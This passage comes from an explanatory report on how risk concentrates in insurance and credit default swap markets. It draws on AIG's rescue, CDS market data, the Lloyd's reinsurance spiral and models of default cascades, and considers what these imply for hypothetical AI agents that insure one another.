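| Rabobank | 0.6 | 1.3% | 12 |

None of these losses would have wiped out a bank. The shortfall would probably have grown, since AIG had to pay its CDO customers another $16.5 billion in collateral between the rescue and early November. Even so, the size of these losses is the best evidence that AIG's failure would not have brought down its main customers directly.

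The last column of the table shows an indirect danger. A bank that loses 5% of its equity has to sell 5% of its assets to keep the same ratio between the two. Together the six banks would have had to sell $312 billion of assets in a falling market, which could have caused losses for banks that had never dealt with AIG. Other firms also would not have known which banks were exposed, and might have stopped lending to all of them.

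Goldman Sachs said it would lose nothing if AIG defaulted, because it held collateral and had bought protection against a default from other large institutions. It owed protection to its own clients whatever happened to AIG. Goldman would not tell the Congressional Oversight Panel who those clients were or who had sold it the protection against AIG, so the Panel could not check how far the chain of obligations extended or whether everyone in it could pay.

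Without AIG's cover, the European banks that had bought it to save capital would have needed about $16 billion more capital in total. The Panel estimates that losing the cover would have reduced Danske Bank's main capital measure from 10.0% to 8.8% of risk-weighted assets. Regulators could have given the banks time to adjust, but the New York Fed did not ask the regulators about this before the rescue.

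AIG's other obligations might have been a greater danger. It owed about $20 billion in short-term commercial paper, roughly four times as much as Lehman, whose failure had already caused turmoil in money market funds. It had also guaranteed the value of about $38 billion of workers' retirement savings. The Panel concludes that letting AIG go bankrupt would have been too dangerous, though it thinks the government could have made creditors share the cost.

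According to PropertyCasualty360 (2011), Peter Wallison, a Republican member of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, wrote in a dissent that the commission had found no evidence that credit default swaps were a significant cause of the wider crisis. The rescue prevented AIG's default, which would have tested this claim, so AIG's history cannot show how far the default of a hub would have spread.

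### What could happen again among AI agents

No AI agent has been in AIG's position, so any comparison is an inference. The closest equivalent would be an agent that sells protection on debts with a market price. Suppose it has $10,000 in cash and has insured $100,000 of loans, and it must post collateral only for price falls beyond 8%. The loans fall in price by 12%, so it posts $4,000. Then the platform that rates agents lowers its score and removes the 8% threshold, which raises the total collateral it owes to $12,000. It fails even though every borrower is still paying. An agent that insures shipments would not face this problem, because a shipment is either lost or not and nobody trades the risk before the outcome is known.

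Agents could also run out of cash much faster than AIG, which negotiated with its customers for over a year before its money ran out. If software priced the insured loans and collected collateral automatically, the same sequence could take minutes. But AIG's unpaid collateral was in effect a loan from its customers, and automatic collection would also stop such debts from building up.

An owner with several agents could repeat AIG's internal mistake. One agent might sell protection on loans while another invests the owner's spare cash in the same loans, each unaware of the other's position. Insurer agents might also all rely on the same AI model, as AIG, Citigroup and Merrill all relied on the same credit ratings.

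Other parts of AIG's failure depended on its own circumstances. A new agent would have no AAA rating and no century-old insurance group behind it, so buyers would probably insist on collateral from the start. But a guarantee from a large company could have the same effect as AIG's rating. Nearly three-quarters of AIG's credit default swaps existed because of a rule on bank capital, and agents have no such reason to buy cover unless a law or a platform gives them one.

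Weak regulation also played a part. Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG's Failure* (2011) reports the commission's view that AIG benefited from choosing a weak federal supervisor and that deregulation barred state insurance regulators from overseeing its swaps. If the law had treated the swaps as insurance, AIG would have had to hold adequate reserves and could not have signed contracts that required it to post collateral. AI agents that sell insurance might escape such rules too, depending on how the law classifies what they sell.

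AI agents may or may not have the incentives that AIG's managers had. Those managers, who had years of reported profits to protect, defended their models long after prices had moved against them. An AI agent could revise its estimates as soon as prices changed, but if its owner rewarded it for collecting premiums and set no capital aside for claims, it would have the same reason as AIG to charge too little.

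AIG's customers received everything they were owed because a government paid. The Congressional Oversight Panel says that markets took the rescue as a sign that other very large firms would be rescued too. Someone who buys cover from an agent with $10,000 in its wallet cannot expect a government rescue, but a customer of an agent owned by a huge technology company might, and would then have less reason to ask whether the agent could pay.

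## Whether traders who choose their own partners create hubs

AIG kept most of the risk it insured, while Lehman Brothers, a dealer, passed most of its risk on. Many firms depended on each, but only AIG resembled the large insurer in the three-insurer pool. Economists have since used confidential records of credit default swaps to find out how common such firms are. These records come from human markets, and no similar records exist for AI agents.

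### Dealers and final holders

Suppose a hedge fund buys $100 of protection on a company's debt from dealer A. Dealer A buys the same protection from dealer B, and B buys it from an asset manager, which keeps the risk. The three contracts add up to $300, but only $100 of risk has moved, from the hedge fund to the asset manager.

If the company defaults and everyone pays, the dealers lose nothing. But if the asset manager can pay only $30, B still owes A $100 and loses $70. A dealer can therefore be a dangerous hub without keeping any of the original risk. The theory that the most risk-tolerant participants should hold the most risk applies only to final holders, such as the asset manager.

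*How does risk flow in the credit default swap market?* (D'Errico, Battiston and colleagues, 2016) traces these chains on four dates between March 2011 and October 2014. Its data cover the positions of 435 firms in swaps on 162 governments and financial companies, about a third of the worldwide market for swaps on single borrowers. For almost every borrower, risk flowed from many protection buyers, through a tightly connected group of dealers, to a smaller number of final holders. Trades between dealers made up roughly 60% to 90% of the total.

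To measure concentration, the researchers squared each final holder's share of the risk, added up the squares and divided one by the result. Ten equal holders give a score of 10. The three insurers with shares of 5%, 15% and 80% give 1.5. D'Errico and colleagues rounded this score to a whole number and calculated how much of the risk that many of the largest holders had:

| Borrowers | March 2011 | October 2014 |
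|---|---|---|
| EU governments, periphery | 4 holders had 82% | 1 holder had 89% |
| EU governments, core | 2 holders had 87% | 3 holders had 74% |
| Other developed countries | 1 holder had 94% | 4 holders had 78% |
| Emerging markets | 1 holder had 97% | 7 holders had 64% |
| Large global banks | 9 holders had 57% | 16 holders had 41% |

These shares are very high, but not all the hubs lasted. In emerging markets, a single firm held nearly all the risk in 2011, but in 2014 seven firms shared about two-thirds of it. When each emerging-market government is scored separately, the average score fell from 3.0 to 1.6 over the same period. Different firms had apparently become the main holders of risk for different countries.

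The final holders were mainly banks and asset managers. Many of the largest had their biggest exposures to similar borrowers, such as several governments on the EU periphery, so they could suffer several losses at once. But the data did not include bonds or index swaps, and some firms that look like final holders may have hedged their risk elsewhere.

### Five sellers with half the risk

In *Concentrated Capital Losses and the Pricing of Corporate Credit Risk*, Siriwardane (2015) used records covering almost the whole American market from 2010 to 2014, including index swaps. For each borrower, Siriwardane subtracted the protection a firm had bought from the protection it had sold. A firm that sold $100 and bought $25 counts as a net seller of $75, and a dealer that buys as much protection as it sells counts as zero.

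Five of the roughly 1,700 firms accounted for about half of all net selling, while the five largest net buyers accounted for only 20% to 25% of net buying. Siriwardane could not see everything the sellers owned, but spot checks on some of the largest suggested that they had not fully hedged.

On average, 96% of the top five sellers stayed the same from one week to the next, but the mix of sellers changed a lot over several years. Dealers made about 80% of net sales in 2010 but only about 40% by early 2014, when fewer than five hedge funds and asset managers made nearly 30%.

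Siriwardane suggests several reasons for the concentration. A swap desk needs specialist staff and systems, which cost too much for a small trader. Firms also tend to stay with partners they know, and the average non-dealer trades with only three other firms. Finally, a seller needs reliable funding to cover daily changes in the value of its contracts, and large firms can get it more cheaply. Siriwardane doubts that relationships are the main reason, because hedge funds grew so much relative to the better-connected dealers.

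### Whether the largest sellers were the most risk-tolerant

Sellers of protection became less willing to bear risk after losing money. The 2011 tsunami in Japan caused losses for firms that had sold protection on Japanese companies. In the following week, the price of protection on American companies rose 2% more if its main sellers had high exposure to Japan than if they had very little. *Limited Investment Capital and Credit Spreads* (Siriwardane, 2019), the published version of this research, found that shocks to sellers' capital explained 12% of weekly price changes, compared with 18% for standard measures of credit risk.

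This supports the idea that a seller's risk tolerance depends on its capital, but it does not show that the five largest sellers tolerated more risk than the other 1,700 firms. A firm can also sell a lot of protection if it starts with little risk.

Suppose three firms have the same risk tolerance but start with exposures of $0, $50 and $100 to the same borrowers. If trading is free, they do best with $50 each. The first firm sells $50 of protection and the third buys it. Someone who saw only the swaps might conclude that the first firm tolerates more risk than the third.

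*OTC Intermediaries* (Eisfeldt, Herskovic and colleagues, 2018) fitted a model of this kind to American swap positions from 2010 to 2013. The model could match the pattern of positions when all traders were equally risk averse and differed only in their starting exposures. Assuming different levels of risk aversion instead gave similar results, so one cannot infer a firm's risk tolerance from the size of its position.

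Regulation can also affect who sells protection. Boyarchenko, Shachar and Costello found that the largest global banks reduced their exposure to corporate credit as new rules came in after the financial crisis, mainly by selling less protection through index swaps. The credit default swap market is therefore good evidence that risk can concentrate in a few firms, but weak evidence that those firms are the most risk-tolerant.

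### How reinsurers in London got their own claims back

Risk can also end up with firms that think they have passed it on. In the 1980s, reinsurers in London sold each other excess-of-loss cover, in which the buyer keeps losses up to an agreed amount and the seller pays anything above that, up to a limit. Many reinsurers thought this protected them from large losses. But their reinsurers had bought similar cover, often from the same group of firms, and the claims came back to them in what insurers called the spiral.

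*Insurance Spirals and the London Market* (Bain, 1999) compares two ways of trading storm risk. If European and Japanese reinsurers swap some of their storm risk, both are safer because storms in the two regions are unrelated. If the Japanese firms then reinsure the European risk in Europe, a European storm leads to claims on the Japanese firms, which then make new claims on European reinsurers.

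In Bain's main example, 200 London insurers cover an oil rig for $6 million each. Each insurer keeps the first $1 million of its loss and buys reinsurance for the rest. A hundred firms outside the group provide a third of the first $1.5 million of this reinsurance, and the London insurers provide everything else to each other. Fifty insurers have $5 million of reinsurance and 150 have $10 million.

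The insurers keep the first $200 million of damage and the outside firms end up with the next $100 million. Now suppose the damage is $301 million, so that the last $1 million comes to $5,000 for each insurer. It moves through the market as follows:

1. Each insurer claims $5,000 from its reinsurers, which are the other London insurers.
2. All 200 do this, so each insurer also receives $5,000 of new claims. Nobody has gained or lost anything, but everyone has used up $5,000 of their reinsurance.
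3. The insurers pass the new claims on and receive the same amount again. They have $3.5 million of reinsurance at this level, so the claims can go round 700 times.
4. The 50 insurers with less reinsurance run out and have to keep the claims they receive, while the other 150 can still pass theirs on. Each of the 50 ends up paying $20,000, which adds up to the whole $1 million.

The last $1 million of damage leads to more than $700 million of claims. If the damage reaches $550 million, each of the 50 insurers has lost $6 million, and each of the other 150 has lost $1 million.

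The best-known real case is Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform destroyed in 1988. *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral* (Bell, 2014) reports an insured loss of $1.4 billion, which led to 43,000 claims on 11,500 reinsurance policies. The claims may have totalled as much as $15 billion. *Piper Alpha*, by the Norwegian marine insurer Gard, puts the loss at $1.6 billion, including liability to third parties, and the claims at over $16 billion. Reinsurance always multiplies claims to some extent, but in Bain's example of three stages without a loop, the claims total only 1.75 times the loss.

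Lloyd's, the insurance market at the centre of the spiral, bore about 55% of the Piper Alpha loss and 31% to 36% of the losses from three major storms between 1987 and 1990. An earlier estimate had put its likely share of the losses from a big American storm at about 15%.

The firms that lost the most were those whose reinsurance ran out first, often because they had misjudged how much they needed. They were not necessarily the most risk-tolerant. Some underwriters thought the highest layers of cover were almost free of risk and sold them far too cheaply. A few understood the spiral and made nearly riskless profits by selling cover for smaller losses and buying reinsurance for larger ones at a lower price.

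The individual investors behind Lloyd's had unlimited liability, so limited liability cannot explain these low prices. But many of these investors left the decisions to specialist underwriters, who could not see the loops either. Bell explains that a typical contract covered a whole portfolio, so underwriters could not tell whether it included a risk that their own firm had already insured.

### Why hubs form in theory

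Economists have several explanations for hubs that do not depend on differences in risk tolerance. In a 2015 model by Atkeson, Eisfeldt and Weill, banks all have the same attitude to risk and pay a fixed cost to enter a swap market, where their traders meet at random. Large banks can spread this cost over more trades. A large bank whose own exposure is close to average has little need to hedge, but it can buy protection from banks with low exposure and sell it at a higher price to banks with high exposure. It becomes a dealer because of its size and starting exposure.

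In Maryam Farboodi's model of lending between banks, hubs form because intermediaries earn a share of the profit on each loan they pass along. Banks with risky investments of their own become intermediaries to earn this profit, and lend to each other more than is good for the system. They accept the risk that their partners will default because intermediation is profitable, not because they are unusually tolerant of risk.

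Adam Zawadowski's 2013 model explains why hubs can stay dangerous after they have formed. Each bank hedges its risks with a few partners and could buy protection against their default. It doesn't, because a default is unlikely and the bank ignores the harm its own failure would do to others, not because it tolerates risk. Zawadowski takes the network of partners as given, so the model does not explain how hubs form.

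Hubs can form even among agents that have no risk to share. In *Strategic Centrality and the Emergence of Core-Periphery Networks*, Arieli, Correia-da-Silva and colleagues (2026) study agents that only want to be well connected, for example to pass on business leads. Each agent pays a fixed cost for every link it creates and benefits from both direct and indirect contacts, but less from more distant ones. The researchers prove that in every equilibrium, all agents link to a central core and the agents outside it do not link to each other, though the core can contain everyone or no one.

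Suppose there are ten agents, a direct contact is worth 0.05, and each further step in a chain multiplies its value by 0.05. If one agent is already a hub, a link to it is worth about 0.074 to each of the others, because it leads to everyone else. A link between two of the others would add only about 0.057. If each link costs 0.06, the other nine agents all connect to the hub but not to each other. If each link costs 0.05, every link is worth having, so everyone connects to everyone and there is no hub.

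Firms also tend to choose partners that resemble them. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2020) cites evidence that two banks are much more likely to trade with each other if their portfolios are correlated. If insurer agents and their customers chose each other the same way, an insurer would be more likely to lose money just when its customers needed to claim.

### If searching and contracting cost almost nothing

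AI agents could find each other and agree on contracts far more cheaply than people can. The example from Arieli and colleagues suggests that this would weaken hubs, but it covers only the number of links, not how much business goes through them. An agent could be connected to a thousand insurers and still buy all its cover from the cheapest one.

Suppose ten insurer agents each offer the same policy at a different fixed price. Every buyer asks a few of them at random and accepts the lowest offer. The score in the last column is the measure of concentration that D'Errico and colleagues used, before rounding:

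| Offers each buyer compares | Share of the cheapest insurer | Concentration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.0 |
| 3 | 30% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 100% | 1.0 |

When prices are fixed, cheaper search creates a hub. If insurers raised their prices as they took on more risk, this extreme result would not occur, and the large insurer in the three-insurer pool would stop at 80% even with free search.

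An insurer whose price does not rise with volume could take the whole market, whether it has plenty of capital or almost none to lose. Easy search would bring customers to both kinds of insurer equally quickly, unless buyers also used it to check whether the insurer could pay claims.

Lower trading costs also let more risk move. In the model by Eisfeldt and colleagues, traders dislike having a large position with any one partner. Suppose two equally risk-tolerant traders start with exposures of $0 and $100. If trade is free, $50 of risk moves to the trader who started with none. If the cost of a large position rises as steeply as the cost of bearing risk, only $25 moves.

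However, cheap trade could make a hub easier to replace. Eisfeldt and colleagues simulated the exit of the dealer that sold the most protection. The price of protection rose by 24% in trades between dealers and by 11% in trades with customers. When everyone could trade with everyone, or trading was free, the price hardly changed, because all the remaining traders could take over the dealer's business. In the real swap market, two firms that did not already trade with each other had only a 0.01% chance of starting to do so in a given week, whereas AI agents might find a new partner in seconds.

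This only works if the other traders can bear enough risk. The dealer in the simulation was small compared with the market. In the three-insurer pool, the large insurer has 80% of the total risk tolerance. If it left, the other two would need a premium of 190 to cover the pool, up from 118, even if finding them cost nothing. The simulation also leaves out any claims that the departing dealer failed to pay.

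Some reasons for concentration in the swap market would matter less to AI agents. Software could do much of the specialist work, and agents would not have to rely on a few familiar partners. But insurers would still need capital to pay claims, and those with cheap funding would keep their advantage.

Cheap contracts could also make spirals more common, since agents could pass the same risk to each other many times. More participants would not necessarily help. Premiums for excess-of-loss cover at Lloyd's rose by 201% between 1983 and 1988, while total premiums rose by 61%. According to Bell, new investors increased the supply of reinsurance and pushed prices down, and the larger number of reinsurers made the spiral grow faster.

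AI agents might detect a loop that London underwriters missed if every contract were in a shared registry and named the risks it covered. If contracts were private, the agents would have the same problem as the underwriters. Bain suggests the simpler remedy of making every buyer of reinsurance keep a significant part of each claim. If the insurers in the oil rig example each kept 20%, the $5,000 claim would shrink to $4,000 on the next round and then to $3,200. Each insurer would receive claims totaling about $25,000 instead of at least $3.5 million, and all 200 would share the final loss equally.

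## When the failure of a hub spreads

Claims in the London spiral circulated among insurers until they reached some with no reinsurance left, which had to pay from their own funds. If such an insurer cannot pay, its customers may be unable to pay their own creditors, which can start a chain of failures called a default cascade.

Economists study cascades mainly with mathematical models of banks, and sometimes with simulations based on real market data. None of the work in this section involves AI agents. But the basic calculation needs only a list of what each participant has and whom it owes, so it would also work for agents that sign contracts with each other.

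### How to calculate who can pay

It can be hard to tell who will default when debts form a loop. Suppose agent A needs money from B to pay C, B needs money from C to pay A, and C needs money from A to pay B. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to calculate all the payments together.

In their model, participants pay their debts in full if they can, and owners keep only what is left. A participant that cannot pay in full hands over everything it has, and its creditors share this in proportion to their claims. The payment p_i that participant i makes is therefore

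p_i = min(D_i, e_i + Σ_j a_ji p_j).

Here D_i is everything i owes, e_i is what it has from outside the network after any losses, and a_ji is the share of j's debts that j owes to i. The solution comes from repeating a simple calculation:

1. Assume that everyone pays in full, and add up what each participant would then have.
2. If a participant would have less than it owes, reduce its payments to what it has.
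3. Add up again with the reduced payments. Some participants that could pay before may now be short.
4. Repeat until the payments stop changing.

Payments can only fall from one round to the next, so they converge. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a solution always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. For example, the solution is unique if a chain of debts leads from every participant to somebody outside the network.

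Loops of debt can make losses larger even when nobody new defaults. Suppose two insurers have both defaulted, and each owes half of its debts to the other. If one loses a further $1, it pays the other 50 cents less. The other then pays back 25 cents less, and so on, until unpaid debts have grown by $2 in total. Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, call this amplification, and reserve the word contagion for defaults that cause new participants to default.

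### One hub compared with four small insurers

Suppose four buyers each have 8 in cash and owe 20 to outsiders, such as suppliers. Insurers owe each buyer 25 for claims and together have assets of 100, exactly enough to pay. If they pay in full, each buyer has 33 and keeps 13 after paying its debts. A buyer fails if it receives less than 12 of its 25.

Four buyers each have 8 of their own and are owed 25 by an insurer. The insurer could be a separate firm for each buyer, with assets of 25, or one hub for all four, with assets of 100. If one of the separate firms loses its 25, its buyer has only 8 and fails. If the hub loses 25, it defaults, but it can still pay each buyer 18.75 from the remaining 75. Each buyer then has 26.75, which is enough to pay its debts.

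Suppose the losses total 60, with three of the small insurers losing 25, 25 and 10. Two buyers receive nothing and fail. The third receives 15, which gives it 23, and the fourth receives its full 25, so both survive. A hub with the same losses would have 40 left, so in the first round of the calculation it would cut its payment to each buyer from 25 to 10. In the second round each buyer would have 18 and owe 20, so all four would fail.

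| Total loss | Insurers | Buyers that fail | Loss to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Four separate | 1 | 12 |
| 25 | One hub | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | Four separate | 2 | 24 |
| 60 | One hub | 4 | 8 |

The hub's losses cause no buyers to fail until those losses exceed 52, the four buyers' combined spare money. Beyond that, all four buyers fail at once.

However, outsiders lose less with the hub even when all four buyers fail. The hub uses up every buyer's spare money before outsiders lose anything, whereas with separate insurers, two buyers keep money that could have covered the others' debts. This advantage can disappear if each failed buyer also loses a fixed amount to lawyers' fees and broken contracts. After a loss of 60, outsiders do better with the hub if that amount is below 8 and worse if it is above 8.

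The hub also does well only if its customers quickly receive whatever money it has left. In *Resilience to contagion in financial networks*, Amini, Cont and Minca (2011) consider the Eisenberg and Noe payments too optimistic, because a failed firm's assets can lose value during their sale. They argue that the most realistic short-term assumption is that creditors get nothing, since settling a bankruptcy can take months.

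This makes a large difference in the example, where the insurers have no spare capital. If the hub lost just 1 and a court froze the other 99, each of the four buyers would have only its own 8 and would fail. If a small insurer lost 1 and a court froze its assets, only one buyer would fail. In a thesis on the same kind of calculation, Kusnetsov finds that models with a single payment date can underestimate the danger. A buyer that has to pay 20 today can default even if its insurer is certain to pay 25 next month.

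### When more links help and when they hurt

The hub example follows the same pattern as other results on how closely participants should be linked. Early work favoured close links. *Financial Contagion Revisited* (Gale, 2017) describes a model that Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale published in 2000, in which four banks protect each other against sudden withdrawals but may also spread losses. A failed bank's losses fall on three creditors if every bank has claims on all the others, but on only one if the banks form a ring, which makes that creditor more likely to fail too.

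Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that this advantage depends on the size of the loss. In their model, each bank also has senior creditors, such as employees or the tax authority, whom it must pay before other banks. All banks owe the same total and have the same total claims, so only the pattern of links differs.

Here is a simplified version with four agents. Each expects 22 from its business, owes 20 to senior creditors, and owes 10 to other agents, which owe it 10 in return. Each therefore has 2 to spare. One agent then suffers a loss, and the number of failures, including that agent, depends on who owes whom:

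| Pattern of debts | Failures after a loss of 7 | Failures after a loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, each owes one neighbour | 3 | 4 |
| Each owes all the others equally | 1 | 4 |
| Two separate pairs | 2 | 2 |

After a loss of 7, the first agent can pay the other agents only 5 of the 10 it owes them. In the fully linked network, the other three agents lose 1.67 each, which they can afford. In the ring, one neighbour loses the whole 5 and fails, and then the next agent fails too.

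After a loss of 20, the first agent cannot fully pay even its senior creditors, so the other agents get nothing from it. In the fully linked network, each of the other agents loses 3.33 and fails. With separate pairs, only the first agent's partner fails, because no debts connect the two pairs. But the first agent's senior creditors then lose 16 instead of 12, because fewer agents contribute their spare money.

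A dense network has more spare money to absorb losses because more members share them, but once losses exceed that money, nothing stops them from reaching everyone. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the fully linked network is the most stable and the ring the most fragile when losses are small, but that networks made up of weakly connected groups are safer than dense ones when losses are large.

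Because large losses are rare, a dangerous network can look safe for years. Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, find that financial systems tend to be "robust-yet-fragile", meaning that a cascade may be very unlikely but extremely widespread if it happens. They warn that surviving large shocks in the past is unlikely to be a reliable guide to the future. In the four-buyer example, the hub could lose 50 without causing any buyer to fail, but a loss of 53 would cause all four to fail.

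The best network therefore depends on how often very large losses happen. Cabrales, Gottardi and Vega-Redondo (2017), in *Risk-sharing and contagion in networks*, look for the pattern of links with the fewest failures on average. In their basic model, firms are identical and a loss sometimes hits one of them at random. All firms should share risk with each other if very large losses are rare enough, and split into the smallest possible groups if such losses are common enough. In between, medium-sized groups may be best, or a single network with some links much weaker than others.

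The four-buyer example gives a simple version of this rule. Let a be the chance of losing 25 and b the chance of losing 60. Separate insurers cause a + 2b failures on average and the hub causes 4b, so the hub is better if the smaller loss is more than twice as likely as the larger one. But Cabrales and colleagues note that very large losses matter more if ten failures at once do more than ten times the harm of one. If four failures together were as bad as ten separate ones, the smaller loss would have to be more than eight times as likely as the larger one for the hub to be better.

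When the best arrangement puts every firm in a medium-sized group, firms that choose their own partners form some groups that are too large and leave one that is too small. Cabrales and colleagues also find that firms should share risk with others whose losses follow a similar pattern. An agent that insures against frequent small delays would do better to avoid a group that covers rare disasters. But their basic model allows only one firm to suffer a direct loss at a time, so it does not cover a flaw in a shared AI model that hits many agents together.

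Participants can also be linked by ownership instead of debt. In a 2014 model by Elliott, Golub and Jackson, firms own shares in each other, and when one goes bankrupt, the extra costs reduce the value of its shareholders. Jackson and Pernoud point out that these links can spread losses before anyone defaults. Suppose an agent owns 40% of a hub worth 100, and the hub's value falls by half. The agent loses 20 even though the hub is still paying every claim. If the agent had only 15 to spare, it would fail before the hub did.

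### Why defaults alone may not spread far

These models show how a cascade could happen, but not how likely it is. Glasserman and Young argue that losses from unpaid debts alone usually spread very little. They first work out the most damage that a failed institution can do. It can pass on no more than it owes to others in the network, so it cannot bring down a group whose combined net worth is greater than

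β × (c − w).

Here c is the value of the institution's assets outside the network, w is its net worth, and β is the share of its debts owed to others in the network. For the 50 largest banks in a 2011 European stress test, β averaged an estimated 14.9%, because most of their debts were to depositors and others outside the banking system. By these estimates, a typical bank could not bring down a group of banks whose combined net worth was more than 3.2 times its own, whatever the pattern of links.

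Glasserman and Young also compared how likely a group of banks was to fail through contagion, where one bank's default brings down the others, and through separate losses on each bank's own assets. Separate losses were usually the more likely cause, even under the cautious assumption that they were independent. For example, BNP Paribas, Santander and Société Générale were at least 6.7 times more likely to all fail from separate losses than from BNP Paribas bringing down the other two. Contagion was more likely only when the other banks were much smaller than the one that failed first.

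Correlated losses make it even more likely that institutions will fail together without any contagion. This supports the view that shared AI models are a greater danger than hubs. Some evidence also comes from Austria, where a study cited by Cabrales and colleagues found that correlation between banks' assets was the main source of systemic risk.

Finally, Glasserman and Young put a limit on how much the links can add to average losses across the whole system. If each bank has at most a 1% chance of losing more than its net worth, and the highest β is 0.43, as they estimated for Europe, the extra loss is at most

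0.01 / (1 − 0.43) = 1.75%.

A terrible year is still possible under this limit, because a cascade that doubled losses once a century might add little to the average. The result also assumes that extreme losses are not too common. If they are, one enormous loss can be more likely than several moderate ones at different banks.

An insurance hub for AI agents would also differ greatly from these banks. If all its customers were agents in the same network, its β would be 1 instead of 0.149, and the formula would give no limit. In the four-buyer example, the hub could pass on losses of up to 100, nearly twice the buyers' combined net worth of 52. The chain would still be short because the buyers owe money only to outsiders. It would be longer if they also owed other agents.

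Differences in size matter too. Glasserman and Young prove that if all institutions have equal outside assets, and their losses follow any of a wide range of distributions, contagion is never more likely than separate failures. A market with a hub does not meet the first condition, because the hub is much larger than its customers.

Acemoglu and colleagues also object that Glasserman and Young's model limits the size of the losses because it has no senior creditors. One of Glasserman and Young's examples shows how much this can matter. A hub has assets of 150. It owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each of four smaller institutions, each of which can absorb a loss of 5. The hub has to lose more than 80 to bring down the other four if all creditors share its losses in proportion to what they are owed, but just over 30 is enough if the outsiders have to be paid first.

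Glasserman and Young reply that banks and outsiders often hold the same kinds of debt, so it is hard to justify ranking creditors by who they are. For AI agents, the ranking would depend on their contracts. If a lender had first claim on everything in an insurer agent's wallet, the insurer's customers would be paid only from what was left.

### How other losses make a cascade worse

Glasserman and Young think a serious cascade usually requires more than unpaid debts, and they examine two possible additional causes, bankruptcy costs and a loss of confidence. They do not conclude that financial networks are safe.

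Bankruptcy costs have to be large to make much difference. Suppose bankruptcy destroys another 50 cents for every dollar a failed bank is short. The most that links can add to average losses in Europe then rises from 1.75% to 4.2%. The effect on a particular hub can be greater. For the hub with assets of 150, the loss needed to make the other four fail falls from 80 to about 57. If every loss from zero to 150 is equally likely, the chance of this contagion rises from 47% to 62%, just above the 61% chance that all five fail from separate losses.

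A loss of confidence can do damage before anybody defaults. If a firm looks less likely to pay, its debts fall in value, and so do the assets of everyone who holds them. Glasserman and Young cite an estimate from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking rules, that about two-thirds of losses from counterparty risk in the 2007–2009 crisis came from such falls in value and one-third from defaults. An agent would face this danger if it had to value its insurance claims at current prices, but not if it only waited for payment.

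Fear can cause defaults that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose two agents each have 2 in cash and owe each other 10, and any agent that defaults has all its money frozen. If each expects the other to pay, both have 12 and can pay. If neither pays, both have only 2, so both default. Jackson and Pernoud treat a shift between such outcomes as a separate kind of systemic risk, because it can happen without any loss on anyone's investments.

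A supervisor would therefore want to know the worst possible outcome as well as the best. *Computing Tarski Fixed Points in Financial Networks* (2026) provides an efficient way to calculate both when defaults are costly. But the supervisor would first have to know about any private contracts.

Forced sales could be the most dangerous addition. They would have been a danger after an AIG default too, because hurried sales lower the price of assets that other firms also own.

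Suppose the hub in the four-buyer example loses 50. It would normally pay each buyer 12.5. With its own 8, each buyer would then have 20.5, just enough to pay its debts of 20. But if the hub has to sell its remaining assets quickly and their price falls by 10%, it raises only 45 and pays each buyer 11.25. If the buyers hold their own 8 in the same assets, each buyer's holding falls to 7.2. Each buyer then has 18.45 and fails, and the buyers' own sales may push the price down further.

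With separate insurers, the same loss of 50 could wipe out two of them and cause two buyers to fail. Those two buyers would have assets of 16 to sell, compared with the hub's 50, so the price would probably fall less. The other two insurers could pay in full and might not have to sell quickly. A hub can therefore turn a loss its customers could have survived into one that causes them all to fail.

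Jackson and Pernoud describe three ways similar investments make defaults between partners more dangerous. Both partners tend to be weak at the same time, one partner's sales reduce the value of what the other owns, and a default then hits a partner that is already in trouble. Together these effects can cause a cascade even when none would alone.

Ritter (2019), in *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, models defaults and forced sales together and finds that they can make each other much worse. The mathematics describes very large networks, but in simulations of defaults alone it already worked well with a few thousand institutions, a plausible size for a market of AI agents.

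### A simulation of American swap dealers

Markose, Giansante and Shaghaghi (2012), in *'Too Interconnected To Fail' Financial Network of US CDS Market*, simulated the failure of a real hub. They used official data on American banks that traded credit default swaps at the end of 2007 and 2008. In 2007 the top five banks had sold more than 97% of the protection sold by banks in the data. By the end of 2008 JP Morgan was the main hub.

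The data included each bank's totals but not who had traded with whom. Markose and colleagues filled in the links using market shares, so that the largest banks traded mostly with each other. They then let one bank fail and assumed that its partners recovered nothing. Any bank whose losses exceeded 6% of its core (Tier 1) capital failed in the next round.

In a simulation of the 2008 network, JP Morgan's failure brought down Morgan Stanley, Citibank, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, HSBC and Merrill Lynch. JP Morgan's direct partners lost $55.19 billion of core capital. The failures stayed among the largest banks and the non-bank firms that traded with them, and most of the smaller banks survived.

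Markose and colleagues repeated the test on a random network with the same number of banks, the same proportion of links and the same total value of contracts. This network had no hubs, yet up to 25 banks failed over successive rounds. They conclude that a market without hubs is not necessarily easier to keep stable.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because contracts in the random network were assigned without regard to a bank's size, so a small bank could end up with as many as JP Morgan. Such a bank would fail easily, with or without a hub. A fairer test would have matched each bank's contracts to its capital.

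The 6% rule is also very strict. A similar rule would have counted Société Générale as a failure if AIG had defaulted, although the bank would have lost only 7.6% of its equity. The simulation leaves out collateral, which would have reduced the losses. It shows that a few dealers were heavily exposed to each other, but it probably overstates how many would have failed.

Markose and colleagues raise a good objection to the more reassuring studies. Researchers who lack data on individual links have often assumed that each bank spreads its business as evenly as possible. This assumption hides the concentrated links through which a cascade would travel, so it is not surprising that many of these studies found little contagion.

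Researchers also disagree about how to identify the most dangerous hub. Markose and colleagues use eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for banks with large exposures to other high-scoring banks. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that ranking banks this way can misidentify the most dangerous one, because a debt causes no loss to the creditor until the borrower runs short of money. Amini and colleagues find that the most dangerous institutions have many links, and that a large share of those links are each big enough to bring down the partner. In the four-buyer example, if a default freezes the hub's money, every link to the hub is that big, because each buyer would lose 25 and has only 13 to spare.

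### When a hub among AI agents would be dangerous

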